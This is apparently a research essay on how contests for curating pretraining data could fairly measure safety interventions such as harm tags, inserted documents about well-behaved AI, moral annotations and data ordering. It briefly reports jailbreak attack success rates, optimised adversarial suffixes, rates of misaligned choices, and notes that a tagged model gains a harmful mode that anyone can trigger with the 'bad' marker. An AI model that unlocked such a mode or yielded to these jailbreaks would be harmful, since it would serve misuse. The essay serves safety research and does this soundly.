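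The second row matters most for a competition. If every training document has a tag and the test has none, the model does much worse than one trained without tags.

A safety marker probably won't bring the same gain in general ability. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. A two-digit score raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.3, while a three-level score, which is still finer than a marker with only "good" and "bad", left it at 46.6.

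Gao and colleagues also tested toxicity, using the same classifier as Korbak and colleagues. Putting the Wikipedia address in the prompt made the output of the model trained with added addresses less toxic. It had a smaller effect in the same direction on the ordinary model, which had no addresses added to its training text, so a tagged entry shouldn't get credit for the whole effect of a prefix.

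### What would happen in DataComp-LM?

DataComp-LM's rules appear to permit ordinary-text tags in the mixing track, but it is unclear whether they permit them in the filtering track. How such an entry would fare can only be inferred from the rules.

The fixed tokenizer would probably split a tag such as "[harmful]" into several tokens. Safe Beam Search could not then read the tag's probability in one step, and the same characters might also appear in ordinary web pages. These problems make tagging harder but don't prevent it, since the web addresses were also plain text and they worked. The fixed training code would also train the model to predict the tag, which Gao and colleagues found slightly harmful.

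The fixed evaluation is a bigger obstacle. It never puts a "good" marker in front of a prompt and never blocks a "bad" one, so it would not measure the main benefit of conditional training. An entry that tagged every segment could rank below the untouched pool, as the 50.3 in the table suggests. A submitter could limit the drop in score by leaving a tenth of the documents untagged. The training script's shuffle would spread these documents through the run, as in the version that scored 56.4, but it would also rule out a final phase without tags.

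Marking only the harmful text might avoid part of the problem. Most of the training text would then have no marker, so a prompt without one would already resemble harmless text. But DataComp-LM's main scores measure accuracy on tasks such as question answering, so they would show any loss of general ability but not whether the marking made the model safer.

### Reserved tokens and one declared prefix

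An alignment competition could allow tags by adding a few reserved tokens to the tokenizer before submitters start work. Submitters could give these tokens any meaning. The organisers would declare a single prefix, such as the first reserved token, and put it before every test prompt for every entry. They would block the reserved tokens in the model's output, as Korbak and colleagues did for two of their tasks, and strip them from user input. Tags written as ordinary text lack this protection because anyone can type them.

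A declared prefix shouldn't penalise teams that don't use tags. A model that has never seen the prefix has only random internal values for it, so adding it could do harm. When Korbak and colleagues added their markers to an already trained model, behaviour and general ability were noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. The simplest solution is to put the prefix in front of most documents in the baseline and in every entry without tags of its own. Fan and colleagues did something similar. They trained a model with an empty pair of markers on 90% of its text and tested it with the same pair. It scored 46.7, the same as with ordinary training.

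The organisers' post-training set needs the prefix as well, for the same reason that *Beyond Safe Data* needed its verdicts in both stages.

The prefix must also be the same for the safety tests and the capability tests. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on common-sense questions was 60.9% when the prompt included the address of a trivia website and 53.6% when it included 4chan's. If submitters could choose a prefix for each test, they could train a model to refuse nearly everything after one prefix and answer well after another, then use whichever prefix scored better on each test.

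### Scoring with and without the prefix

Even if every model is tested with the same prefix, it's unclear whether an entry improved the model in general or only its behaviour after the prefix. Scoring every model with and without the prefix would settle that and needs no extra training. Gao and colleagues' results on the ten general tests show what such scores would look like, although they wrote a suitable address for each test rather than using one for all.

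| | No address in the prompt | Address in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Training with addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 |

The tagged model achieves 1.0 of the total 1.5-point gain without an address at test time. Adding an address at test time raises the tagged model's score by another 0.5 points but the ordinary model's by only 0.1, so about 0.4 points come from using addresses in both training and testing.

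The score without the prefix also matters for safety, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the prefix out. They can also supply the "bad" marker, and conditional training teaches the model what to write after it. Tagging therefore builds in a harmful mode that filtering doesn't. A third score, under the worst reserved token, would show how harmful that mode is. This makes tagging a poor choice for weapons knowledge in an open model, even if it works well for rudeness.

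### Shuffling the tags

Neither score shows whether the tags worked because they were on the right documents. To test that, organisers can keep the same number of markers of each kind but assign them to documents at random. The markers then carry no information, and a model that learned this would treat them all alike. With the declared prefix in place for every model,

*S*(tags) − *S*(no tags) = [*S*(tags) − *S*(shuffled tags)] + [*S*(shuffled tags) − *S*(no tags)].

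The first bracket is the effect of labelling the right text, and the second is the effect of having markers at all.

Part of the gain from metadata may have nothing to do with what the metadata says. Fan and colleagues put five meaningless tokens in front of their documents and scored 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 47.7 for web addresses. This isn't quite a shuffled control, because every document got the same tokens. The random strings that Gao and colleagues used don't test this, because each source kept its own string, so the strings still grouped documents by source.

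The shuffled control requires one more training run, which takes about 26 hours on a single H100 chip at DataComp-LM's smallest scale but 3,700 hours at the scale with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. Teams could share a control if they place the same number of markers in the same way. Otherwise, the organisers could run it only for the leading tagged entries, after the scores with and without the prefix show a gain to explain.

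## Should submitters be allowed to choose the order of the data?

DataComp-LM shuffles the data, so submitters can't choose its order, for example to leave tags out of the last tenth of training. Several safety studies suggest that timing matters, though they disagree about which timing is best. It's also unclear whether submitters or organisers should control the order. Submitters choose the data and organisers set the training recipe, but a document's effect depends partly on when in training the model reads it.

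### Order and the learning rate

A model learns in steps. At step *t*, training changes the parameters θ according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · *u*ₜ,

where *u*ₜ is the direction of change computed from the current batch of documents and ηₜ is the learning rate, which scales the change. The recipe sets ηₜ for every step in advance. A submitter who moves a document from the middle of training to the end therefore also changes the learning rate that applies to it. (Order would matter even at a constant rate, because *u*ₜ also depends on what the model has already learned.)

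Suppose a submitter puts all the safety documents in the last tenth of training. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave from its peak to zero, and it averages about 0.8% of the peak in the last tenth. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the rate stays at its peak until the last tenth, then falls linearly to zero, averaging 50% of the peak. Each update on the safety documents would be about 60 times larger under the second schedule, though the final effect needn't be. An order that wins under one schedule could therefore easily fail under the other.

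Late text also has an advantage, since little or nothing comes after it to overwrite what the model learned. The two effects oppose each other, and experiments on timing usually change both at once. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, then rose to 0.000225 for midtraining. The model learned from midtraining documents at about eight times the average learning rate used for documents in the last tenth of pretraining.

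### Amount and density

A later start has another side effect. The amount of safety text is its share of the training text multiplied by the length of the phase that contains it:

safety tokens = share × phase length.

If the phase gets shorter, either the amount falls or the share rises. An experimenter could avoid this by moving a phase of fixed length, say from the first tenth of training to the last, but none of the three studies below did so. When their timing differs, the amount or the share therefore differs too.

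### Four starting points

The most direct test of timing is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which used models with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens of training text. The researchers took their interventions from Maini and colleagues: rewritten harmful pages, dialogues with refusals, moral lessons and, in one of two sets of experiments, the tag for harmful text. They added these interventions to the safe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and trained each model on only safe text until then. They trained a fourth model, the filtered one, on only safe text throughout.

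The table shows which start gave the safest model under ordinary decoding and under Safe Beam Search, which drops drafts when the harm tag is likely to come next.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful texts, before post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| The same, after further training on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
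| Suffixes optimised to break each model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, which involved no harmful material. Before post-training, the filtered model was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding.

The researchers suggest that Safe Beam Search needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which a model learns better with more training. This fits their tests of the models' internal activity, in which a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text best when the model was trained with tags from the start. But in the last row of the table, Safe Beam Search worked better with a delayed start, which doesn't fit their explanation. For ordinary decoding, they suggest that the effects of safety training last longer in a model that already has general knowledge, but they didn't test this.

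Earlier starts didn't harm general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, in order from the earliest start to the filtered model. Most of the gap between those two models comes from one trivia test, on which the earliest start scored 12.7% and the filtered model scored 6.0%. Models with earlier starts answered harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary decoding, but refused them slightly more often under Safe Beam Search.

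The main weakness is that later starts also meant less intervention text. The 20% start gave the model about 80% as much as the 0% start, and the 60% start about 40%. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that more intervention text didn't consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. That doesn't follow, because an intermediate amount could be best whatever the timing. In the experiments with 4chan text, for instance, the benefit for steering peaked when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and those experiments didn't vary timing. To settle the question, the researchers would need a model trained on 40% of the intervention text, spread evenly over the whole run.

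The error bars for ordinary decoding cover five random seeds. They probably reflect variation between sampled answers rather than between pretraining runs, because the researchers averaged their results over five samples and one pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 H100 chips.

### Documents about AI, early and late

*Alignment Pretraining* used three schedules for adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. One model read them throughout pretraining and midtraining (5.5 billion tokens), and another read them only in midtraining (0.5 billion). A third finished midtraining without them and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half of which were from these documents. The second and third models read about the same amount of synthetic text, but it made up 1% of the training text in midtraining and 50% in the continued training.

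The next table gives the percentage of article questions on which each model chose the misaligned action after post-training, with standard errors. The columns differ in how the system prompt described the model.

| Aligned documents | No description | "AI assistant" | "Helpful AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 ± 1.8 | 41.0 ± 1.7 | 40.3 ± 1.7 | 33.5 ± 2.2 |
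| Throughout | 13.2 ± 1.5 | 12.4 ± 1.1 | 14.1 ± 0.9 | 9.3 ± 0.8 |
| Midtraining only | 24.2 ± 2.0 | 20.2 ± 3.2 | 22.2 ± 3.0 | 13.8 ± 2.1 |
| Continued training only | 15.2 ± 0.7 | 14.4 ± 0.9 | 14.3 ± 0.8 | 9.4 ± 0.5 |

Inserting the documents throughout beat midtraining alone under every prompt, by 4.5 to 11 points, or 2 to 4.4 standard errors if the errors are independent. The model with continued training scored within 2 points of the one trained on documents throughout, well inside the margin of error, although it was trained on a tenth as many synthetic tokens. It also did better than the midtraining model, so the results don't show that earlier is better, and density may matter as much as timing.

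According to the paper, midtraining alone captures most of the benefit. It captured 81% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, but only 49% with no description.

Before post-training, adding the documents only in midtraining worked better than inserting them throughout training. Adding them in continued training worked better still, leaving misaligned choices on only 0.9% of questions, so the latest documents had the largest effect. Models that saw the documents late then lost more of their advantage in post-training. A contest would therefore have a different winner if it tested models straight after pretraining rather than after post-training.

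Inserting misaligned documents late also made them more damaging. When a model was trained on them only in midtraining or continued training, its misalignment rate after post-training rose by about 9 points under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, whereas training on them throughout lowered it. This counts against the simple theory that the effects of early training last while those of late training fade.

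### Comments from the first token

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of text better. They trained models on moral comments either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining (here, the last stage of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero). For the midtraining version, they took a model that had seen no comments, showed it the annotated documents again and trained it only on the comments. Both versions therefore learned from the same tokens, but the comments were about ten times as dense in the midtraining version.

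Including comments from the first token worked better for values than adding them in midtraining. At 3 billion parameters, the early version avoided risky choices in the moral dilemmas 19 points more often than the midtraining version and scored 14 points higher on the hardest constitution questions. The midtraining version did no better on the dilemmas than the model without comments. Among 16 values, the early version ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the midtraining version and the models without comments ranked learning and creativity highest.

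For jailbreaks, midtraining was as good or slightly better. A third version was trained on every comment once in pretraining and again in midtraining, and it did well on both values and jailbreaks. But it had twice as much exposure to the comments, so the result doesn't show that splitting the same exposure between the two stages would work.

The early version kept its lead on values after the researchers trained each finished model on 60,000 chemistry examples. Resistance to jailbreaks did not last as well. On one set of direct requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data returned the rate to about 2% for every model.

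The learning rate averaged about 95% of its peak for the early comments, compared with 50% for the late ones. The midtraining stage also took about 73,000 steps, instead of the 25,000 in the stage it replaced, because each sequence contained a single document and a lot of padding. These differences may explain part of the gap in values, though it's less obvious how they would make midtraining protect better against jailbreaks.

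The larger gaps are probably not due to the choice of test questions. There are 217 hard constitution questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 4.8 points, and a gap of 14 points is nearly three times that. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was about 7 points on these questions, which could be chance, and only about 4 points on the dilemmas.

### Where the studies disagree

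The studies conflict most clearly on whether midtraining can change values. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding synthetic documents only in midtraining cut misaligned choices after post-training by 26% to 59%, depending on the prompt and the test. Minder and colleagues found that comments in midtraining had no benefit on the dilemmas. This could be because the documents described AI systems in nearly the same situations as the test questions, while the comments were about web pages. The learning rate is a less likely explanation, since in both studies it averaged about half the stage's peak while the model trained on the late text.

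Their results on harmful requests are easier to reconcile. Minder and colleagues found midtraining sufficient for resisting jailbreaks, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found no advantage under ordinary decoding in starting interventions at the first token. Refusals may depend more on recent training than values do. But the interventions in that study always continued until the end of pretraining, so even the models that started earliest had recent exposure.

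In these studies, every model given safety text early in training was also given it late. The results therefore can't show whether safety text helps because it shapes what the model learns afterwards or because the model keeps training on it. Putting it only in the first tenth of training should work fairly well if the first explanation is right, and fail if the second is.

The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* don't show whether a second pretraining run would give the same ranking, because they cover eight versions of the prompt and each condition has one training run. Minder and colleagues likewise say that their results hold for one random seed. A gap of 19 points is unlikely to vanish in a second run, but the 2-point gaps between including documents throughout training and using continued training could easily reverse.

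### Curricula in BabyLM

BabyLM offers a broader but less controlled test of how data order affects capabilities. The findings paper for the first edition reports on more than 30 submissions. Many used curriculum learning, often ordering text from easy to hard, and these attempts were largely unsuccessful, with a few modest improvements.

This is a reason to doubt that a submitter can pick a good order by intuition. It is weaker evidence about safety, because going from short sentences to long ones differs from starting moral comments after 20% of training. BabyLM entrants could also change their model and training method, so the contest didn't isolate the effect of order. The closest safety result is from Cho and colleagues, who found little or no lasting effect from the order of their constitutional documents. However, they varied the order within midtraining, not when the documents were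 introduced.

### What a shuffle leaves open

Shuffling the whole training set spreads every entry's inserted documents throughout training. If a submitter adds 80,000 documents, 8,000 of them, give or take a hundred or so, land in the last tenth of training. The submitter can't start the insertions late, stop them early or concentrate them near the end.

DataComp-LM's rules require a shuffle of the training set but don't mention rearranging text within a document, so they seem to let submitters choose the order there. In a track that allows new text, a submitter could write a harmful request followed by a refusal, or always put a comment after a page. Where the rules allow documents to be joined, a submitter could also join an easy explanation and a hard one so that the easy one always comes first.

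Submitters who set an order by joining documents can control it only within the model's context window. That window was 2,048 tokens for pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining* and in the experiments by Minder and colleagues, so this method can't reproduce a curriculum over billions of tokens. Organisers could rule it out by forbidding submitters to join documents, but they can't sensibly forbid order in general, because every annotation has to be placed somewhere in the text.

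### Should the shuffle stay?

The best reason to keep the shuffle is that it leaves submitters with fewer choices. Apart from chance, any difference in score between two shuffled entries comes from the text they contain and how often it appears. If submitters could choose the order, a team could win by reordering another team's documents. Teams with more compute could also try more orders, and the winning order might work well only with the contest's learning-rate schedule.

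Shuffling also sacrifices less safety than it might seem to. It spreads the inserted text throughout training, an approach that did best or about equally well after post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*. In the other study, this approach worked better for values than midtraining did. On current evidence, a shuffled contest would mainly miss possible gains from introducing the text later and from extra exposure to it near the end of training.

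But it also rules out a cheaper kind of experiment. Suppose the organisers train one model on the pool for 90% of the budget, save it, and let each team choose only the last tenth. For 20 teams, this takes

0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9

full training runs instead of 20. Developers could apply the winning method to a model they already have, without starting again. It might even need less text than the published studies used. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate of misaligned choices usually settled fairly early in midtraining.

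Late insertion doesn't always take less compute. Minder and colleagues' midtraining stage took about 1,900 GPU-hours, almost a third of the 6,300 for a complete run, mostly because of padding. They say that packing several documents into each sequence would remove most of the extra compute.

A contest of late insertions could also favour methods that improve refusals over methods that improve values. It makes sense as a separate track, but the results don't justify replacing the shuffled contest with it.

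### Phases fixed in advance

Organisers could give submitters some control over order by dividing the budget into three phases, the first 10%, the middle 80% and the last 10%, and shuffling each phase separately. Submitters would assign each document they insert or annotate to one or more phases, while the rest of the training text would stay in the same random order for all entries. The cap on new text would apply to the total across all three phases, so a document used in two phases would count twice.

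If the first and last phases are the same size, a team can move a set of documents from the first to the last without changing the number of tokens or their share of the phase. At DataComp-LM's smallest scale, each of these phases has 820 million tokens. A team's whole 1% allowance is 82 million tokens, or 10% of either phase. This design would also supply the missing test of a model trained on safety text early and not afterward.

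A set of documents can appear in one or more of the three phases, which gives seven possibilities. Break points at 20% and 60% would let teams replicate the published delayed starts. Three phases are enough for a first contest, and adding a fourth for the last tenth would raise the number of possibilities to 15.

The learning rate would still differ between the first and last phases. Organisers should choose a schedule that keeps the rate reasonably high until the last phase begins, and publish it before anyone enters. With a cosine schedule that falls to zero, late documents might have little effect only because the model has almost stopped learning. Rerunning the leading entry under another schedule would show whether its order works more generally.

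### Shuffling the winning entry

Organisers can test whether the order helped by training a second model on the same documents, with the same number of copies of each, in random order. This control is simpler than those for rewriting or insertion, because nobody has to write neutral text in a matching style. If the model trained in the submitter's order scores 12 points above the baseline and the one trained in random order scores 10 above it, most of the gain came from the documents, and the order added at most a couple of points.

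A single shuffled run might score unusually high or low by chance, though. Organisers could train on the same data three times, each in a different random order, which would also show how much scores vary between runs. At the smallest scale, three runs take about 78 hours on one H100 chip. Organisers could limit this to entries that beat the best shuffled entry, since the others show no gain that order might explain.

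## Which rules make safety interventions comparable?

Shuffling a winning entry's documents measures the effect of their order because the text stays the same. But most tracks in existing competitions let submitters combine operations, so most pairs of entries differ in several ways. How well a ranking measures the effect of a safety intervention therefore depends on what else the track allows.

| Track | Remove | Repeat | Rewrite | Annotate | Insert | Tag, with use at test time | Reorder |
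|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp filtering | allowed | allowed | barred | barred | barred | barred | barred |
| DataComp BYOD | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | unclear | barred |
| DataComp-LM filtering | allowed | allowed | allowed | unclear | barred | barred | barred |
| DataComp-LM mixing | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | barred | barred |
| BabyLM Strict 2026 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | unclear | allowed |

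For the column on tags, a submitter must be able to put a marker both in the training text and in front of the test prompts. Li and colleagues forbid changes to the evaluation code, so submitters can't add the marker to the test prompts in either DataComp-LM track. DataComp's BYOD rules let a submitter put a marker in the captions but don't mention the wording of the test prompts. BabyLM entrants supply the function that scores a sequence of words, and the rules leave open whether that function may add a marker first.

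### Why BabyLM scores don't isolate the data

BabyLM's Strict track has the most permissive rules in the table, but its scores are the hardest to attribute to data. Choshen and colleagues let entrants use any training objective, set any hyperparameters and design their own architecture, and entrants needn't use the supplied corpus. BabyLM fixes only the budget, whereas data competitions normally also fix the pool and the recipe.

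Write *S*(*f*, *r*) for the score of training data *f* under recipe *r*. The gap between two BabyLM entries is then

*S*(*f*₁, *r*₁) − *S*(*f*₂, *r*₂) = [*S*(*f*₁, *r*₁) − *S*(*f*₂, *r*₁)] + [*S*(*f*₂, *r*₁) − *S*(*f*₂, *r*₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of the data and the second is the effect of the recipe. To calculate them, somebody has to train a model that neither team submitted, using one team's data and the other team's recipe. Entrants must provide a download link for any custom corpus, so an outside researcher could train this model, but the organisers don't require it.

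An entrant can avoid the problem by training one of the organisers' baseline models on a new corpus and changing nothing else. The 2026 baselines include GPT-BERT, which comes from an earlier winning entry, so the entrant wouldn't have to start from a weak design. However, anyone who wants to win has good reason to change the recipe too.

### The SafeLM mismatch

Comparisons are harder still when two models come from separate projects. Minder and colleagues report results for SafeLM, Maini and colleagues' model, alongside those for their own 1.7-billion-parameter models. They include it only for context, not as one of their data-matched models, because it trained on about ten times as many tokens. Its corpus was different too. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than their models but did worst on their constitution questions. Neither result shows whether moral comments are a better use of pretraining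 data than rewritten pages, refusals and tags.

The researchers removed one difference by applying their own post-training to SafeLM's pretrained version. As described earlier, SafeLM then refused far fewer harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often, so its original post-training seems to explain part of its behaviour. Equalising the number of training tokens and the corpus would require pretraining a new model.

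Minder and colleagues matched their models closely. Even the filtered model, which skipped learning on the flagged documents with no replacements for them, trained on every other document at the same step as the unfiltered model. A data competition can't match entries this way, because switching off learning on flagged documents requires changing the training code.

If both teams had entered the same contest, with the same pool, budget and post-training stage, this mismatch would have disappeared. But the contest would still have compared moral comments with a package of filtering, rewriting, refusals, moral lessons and tags, and the score wouldn't show which parts of the package helped.

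### Why a win in a wider track proves little

Suppose a narrow track permits the operations in F₁, a wide track permits those in F₂, and F₁ is a subset of F₂. As explained earlier, the best achievable score can't be lower in the wide track:

max *S*(*f*) over F₂ ≥ max *S*(*f*) over F₁.

A higher score in the wide track may therefore be due only to the extra freedom, so it is weak evidence that the winning team did anything better than the teams in the narrow track.

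DataComp's two tracks are nested in this way, and so are DataComp-LM's. The inequality holds for the best possible entries, but not necessarily for the submitted ones. DataComp's best baseline, for example, came from its filtering track. The inequality also doesn't apply when neither track contains the other. If one track permits only filtering and another only insertion, either could have the higher best possible score.

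### An invented example

In a hypothetical contest with a safety score from 0 to 100, Team A enters the narrow track with a very good filter and scores 60. Team B enters the wide track with a filter that misses a lot, but a language model rewrites many of the bad pages that get through, and the team scores 64. On a joint leaderboard, B ranks above A, so a developer might copy B's whole pipeline, including its weaker filter.

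Two more training runs show why that would be a mistake. One uses B's filter without the rewriting, and the other uses A's filter with B's rewriting.

| | No rewriting | B's rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| B's filter | 53 | 64 |
| A's filter | 60 | 69 |

Rewriting adds 11 points with B's filter and 9 with A's, perhaps because a better filter leaves fewer bad pages to rewrite. Replacing B's filter with A's adds 7 points without rewriting and 5 with it. B's lead of 4 points is therefore 11 points from rewriting minus 7 from a worse filter. The best combination, A's filter with rewriting, scores 69, but neither team entered it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the combinations of filtering and insertion in the same way.

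The two-by-two design is also less sensitive to noise. Suppose repeated runs of the same entry vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so B's 4-point lead could be luck. The average effect of rewriting over the two filters is 10 points, with a standard error of only 1.5 points because it uses all four runs. The 2-point overlap has a standard error of 3 points, so four runs are too few to tell whether it exists.

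An entry that combines five operations has 2⁵ = 32 versions with each operation switched on or off, and each added operation doubles that number. Ablation, which means rerunning the entry with the operations left out one at a time, takes only six runs, including the full entry. At DataComp-LM's smallest scale, where a run takes 26 hours on an H100 chip, the 32 versions take 832 hours and the six runs take 156.

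Ablation can miss the effect of components that do the same job. If a filter and a tag each prevent the same failure, removing either one alone changes nothing, and both look useless. Organisers could guard against this by also removing components in pairs when they target the same kind of text.

Combining two teams' methods works only if each method runs on the other team's data. DataComp-LM's software makes this fairly easy for many methods, because submitters build their pipelines from small programs that each take one document and return a list of documents. Some programs keep or discard a document, some add information about it, such as its language, and others change its text. Organisers could run team A's filter and then team B's rewriter with little extra work. Steps that need the whole corpus at once, such as removing duplicates, are harder to move between pipelines.

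### What MLPerf does about extra freedom

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the association MLCommons, deals with a similar problem in computer hardware. Its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions. In the Closed division, submitters must use the same model and optimizer as the reference version, so that a faster time reflects the hardware or software framework. In the Open division, they may use any machine learning approach that reaches the target, so a faster time could come from a better chip, a better model or both.

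MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons between the divisions only if whoever makes the comparison identifies every way in which the Open result would fail to qualify as Closed. The guidelines also forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf, which would rule out a comparison like the one with SafeLM.

An alignment contest could adopt the disclosure rule with almost no extra work. Next to team B's score on the leaderboard, the organizers would note that the entry doesn't qualify for the narrow track because a named model rewrote, say, 3% of its documents. The note would alert readers to the difference, but only further training runs could show whether the rewriting added 11 points.

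MLCommons also publishes a margin for random variation of about 2.5% for imaging benchmarks and 5% for the others. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes over the data than the reference version with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts the result to the expected number of passes. A data contest has no such reference for identifying a lucky safety score, but its organisers could train a model on each leading entry several times and publish the spread of scores.

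### What happened in an open data contest

DCVLR, a NeurIPS 2025 contest in curating data for models that reason about images, had a single open track. Each team could submit up to 10,000 training examples from any source, made by any method. The organisers trained the same model, with about 8 billion parameters, on every dataset. They didn't disclose which model it was, so teams could test their data on other models but couldn't tune it to this one.

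Four of the eight teams on the final leaderboard beat the baseline of 38.83%. The winner scored 46.12%, about 7 points above it. Two others beat it by about 3 points, and the fourth by 0.01 points. The remaining four scored below the baseline, the last by more than 18 points, even though teams could choose their data freely.

Because everyone used the same model, the ranking is good evidence about which dataset was best for it. It is weaker evidence about methods, since two teams could differ in their source data, selection and use of generated text. Every team had to release its code and write a technical report, but ablations were optional. The organisers gave a separate prize for innovation in data curation, which went to the team in third place. Such a prize can reward a good method that lost because of weak source data, but the judges still have to work out which methods are good.

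### Three designs and what they cost

An alignment contest could have one open track, a separate track for each operation, or nested tracks with required ablations. Suppose 24 teams each submit one main entry.

With one open track, the organisers train 24 models and a baseline, and rank all the teams together. The ranking shows which dataset gives the safest model, but not which operation was responsible.

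Separate tracks make a win much easier to interpret. Six tracks could cover filtering (including repeats), rewriting, annotation, insertion, tagging and order. Each winner would also need a matched control, such as a neutral rewrite or shuffled tags, which brings the total to 31 runs. But each track would have only four teams on average. With eight teams, as on DCVLR's final leaderboard, some tracks would have one entrant or none. BabyLM's Interaction track had this problem before the merger, as did a track for learning from images and text. Separate tracks also don't measure how well two operations work together.

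Nested tracks could have three levels:

- The narrow track permits removing and repeating pool documents.
- The middle track also permits rewriting them and attaching labels or tags from a fixed list.
- The wide track also permits free-text comments and inserted documents, up to a cap.

Each middle-track entry would come with a stripped version that uses only the narrow track's operations. Each wide-track entry would come with two stripped versions, one for each narrower track. Entries in the narrow, middle and wide tracks would therefore take one, two and three runs each. With eight teams per track, that makes 8 + 16 + 24 = 48 runs. Adding one baseline and a matched control for each track's winner brings the total to 52.

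The stripped versions are also legal entries in the narrower tracks, so the organisers can rank them there. The narrow ranking would then have 24 entries, the middle one 16 and the wide one eight. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by contrast, each submission counts only for the track its team chose.

| Design | Training runs | H100 hours at the smallest scale | Entries in each ranking |
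|---|---|---|---|
| One open track | 25 | 650 | 24 |
| Six separate tracks | 31 | 806 | 4 on average |
| Three nested tracks | 52 | 1,352 | 24, 16 and 8 |

Nested tracks take about twice as much compute as one open track, but they show what each extra permission added to each entry. The number of runs rises as more teams choose the wide track, reaching 76 if all 24 do. If only eight teams enter, with three in the narrow track, three in the middle and two in the wide, their entries take 15 runs, and the narrow, middle and wide rankings have eight, five and two entries. The wide ranking would then be nearly worthless as a contest, but its entries would still provide usable data about rewriting and insertion.

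Nested tracks also suit the safety evidence, because the published studies often combine operations whose effects don't simply add up. They are the best of the three designs for a contest that can run about twice the training.

Data order is hard to fit into this scheme. The simplest solution is to shuffle every entry in all three tracks and test timing in a separate contest with fixed phases.

### What exactly should a stripped version contain?

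The rules have to define how to strip out an intervention, because the method can change the result. Suppose team B rewrites the refund post to explain why the trick is fraud. To strip out the rewriting, B could restore the original post or delete the post entirely. Restoring it tests whether rewriting is better than doing nothing, while deleting it tests whether rewriting is better than removal.

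Restoring the original is the better default because the two versions then contain the same documents and differ only in wording. But a safety developer who found a harmful page would probably not leave it unchanged, so for the winning entry the organisers should also run the version that deletes documents instead of restoring them. If a document was inserted, the stripped version restores the pool text it displaced.

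Teams could also abuse the stripped versions. If there were a prize for the largest gain from rewriting, team B would do better to keep its weak filter, since its rewriting adds 11 points with that filter but only 9 with team A's. Organisers can avoid this incentive by ranking entries on their full score and publishing the contributions without a prize. They could then do one extra run that combines the best filter with the best rewriting, which in the example produces the 69-point model.

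### Which scale should the ablations use?

Running the ablations on small models saves a lot of compute, provided that small models give the same ranking as large ones. Li and colleagues checked this for ten ways of curating data by comparing scores at smaller scales with scores at 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.838 for the smallest scale (412 million parameters) and 0.956 for the next one up (1.4 billion).

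Those scores measured capability, though, and some safety effects are less stable. For example, Minder and colleagues' smaller model showed barely any benefit from moral comments in dilemmas.

The scale with 1.4 billion parameters is a reasonable compromise. Each run at that scale takes 240 H100 hours, so the 52 runs of the nested design take 12,480 hours, less than two runs at DataComp-LM's largest scale, which take 7,300 hours each. The organisers could then repeat the leading entries and their stripped versions with a larger model. They should not treat a null result for annotation at the smaller scale as conclusive.

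### How can organisers check the entries?

Organisers can check a list of document identifiers exactly. They confirm that each identifier belongs to the pool, rebuild the training set from their own copy and train on that. This leaves nothing else to inspect in the data, but organisers can't tell from the list how the team chose the documents. For example, a team could have trained the classifier it used to select documents on leaked test prompts. BabyLM limits what entrants can gain from knowing the tests by releasing some tasks only shortly before the deadline.

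Labels, tags and comments are nearly as easy to check. After a program deletes everything the team added, the remaining text must match the pool document character for character. Another program can confirm that the labels come from the permitted list and that the comments stay within the cap.

Rewriting is much harder, because the original text is gone and no program can reliably decide whether the new version contains outside material. Organisers need at least three things:

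- Each rewritten document should carry the identifier of its source. DataComp-LM's software handles most documents one at a time, so a pipeline can pass the identifier along.
- The team should release its code, its prompts and the exact version of its generator model. Organisers can then rerun a sample. Generators often choose words at random, so the new text may differ unless the team also fixes the random choices, but it should be of the same kind.
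- People should compare a random sample of rewrites with their sources and look for names, figures and arguments that the source doesn't contain.

The sample can be small. If a share *p* of the rewrites contains imported material, the chance that *n* random checks miss all of it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the rewrites contain imported text, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of missing all of it, however large the corpus is. At two minutes per document, those checks take ten hours. If only 0.1% of the rewrites contain imported text, 300 checks find an example about a quarter of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one requires about 3,000 checks.

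Even 1% is not negligible. In the earlier example with 400,000 harmful documents, 1% is 4,000 documents, or about 4 million tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh changed a finished model's answers about animals with 5.12 million tokens. Organisers should therefore add some targeted checks, starting with rewrites that are much longer than their sources or share few words with them.

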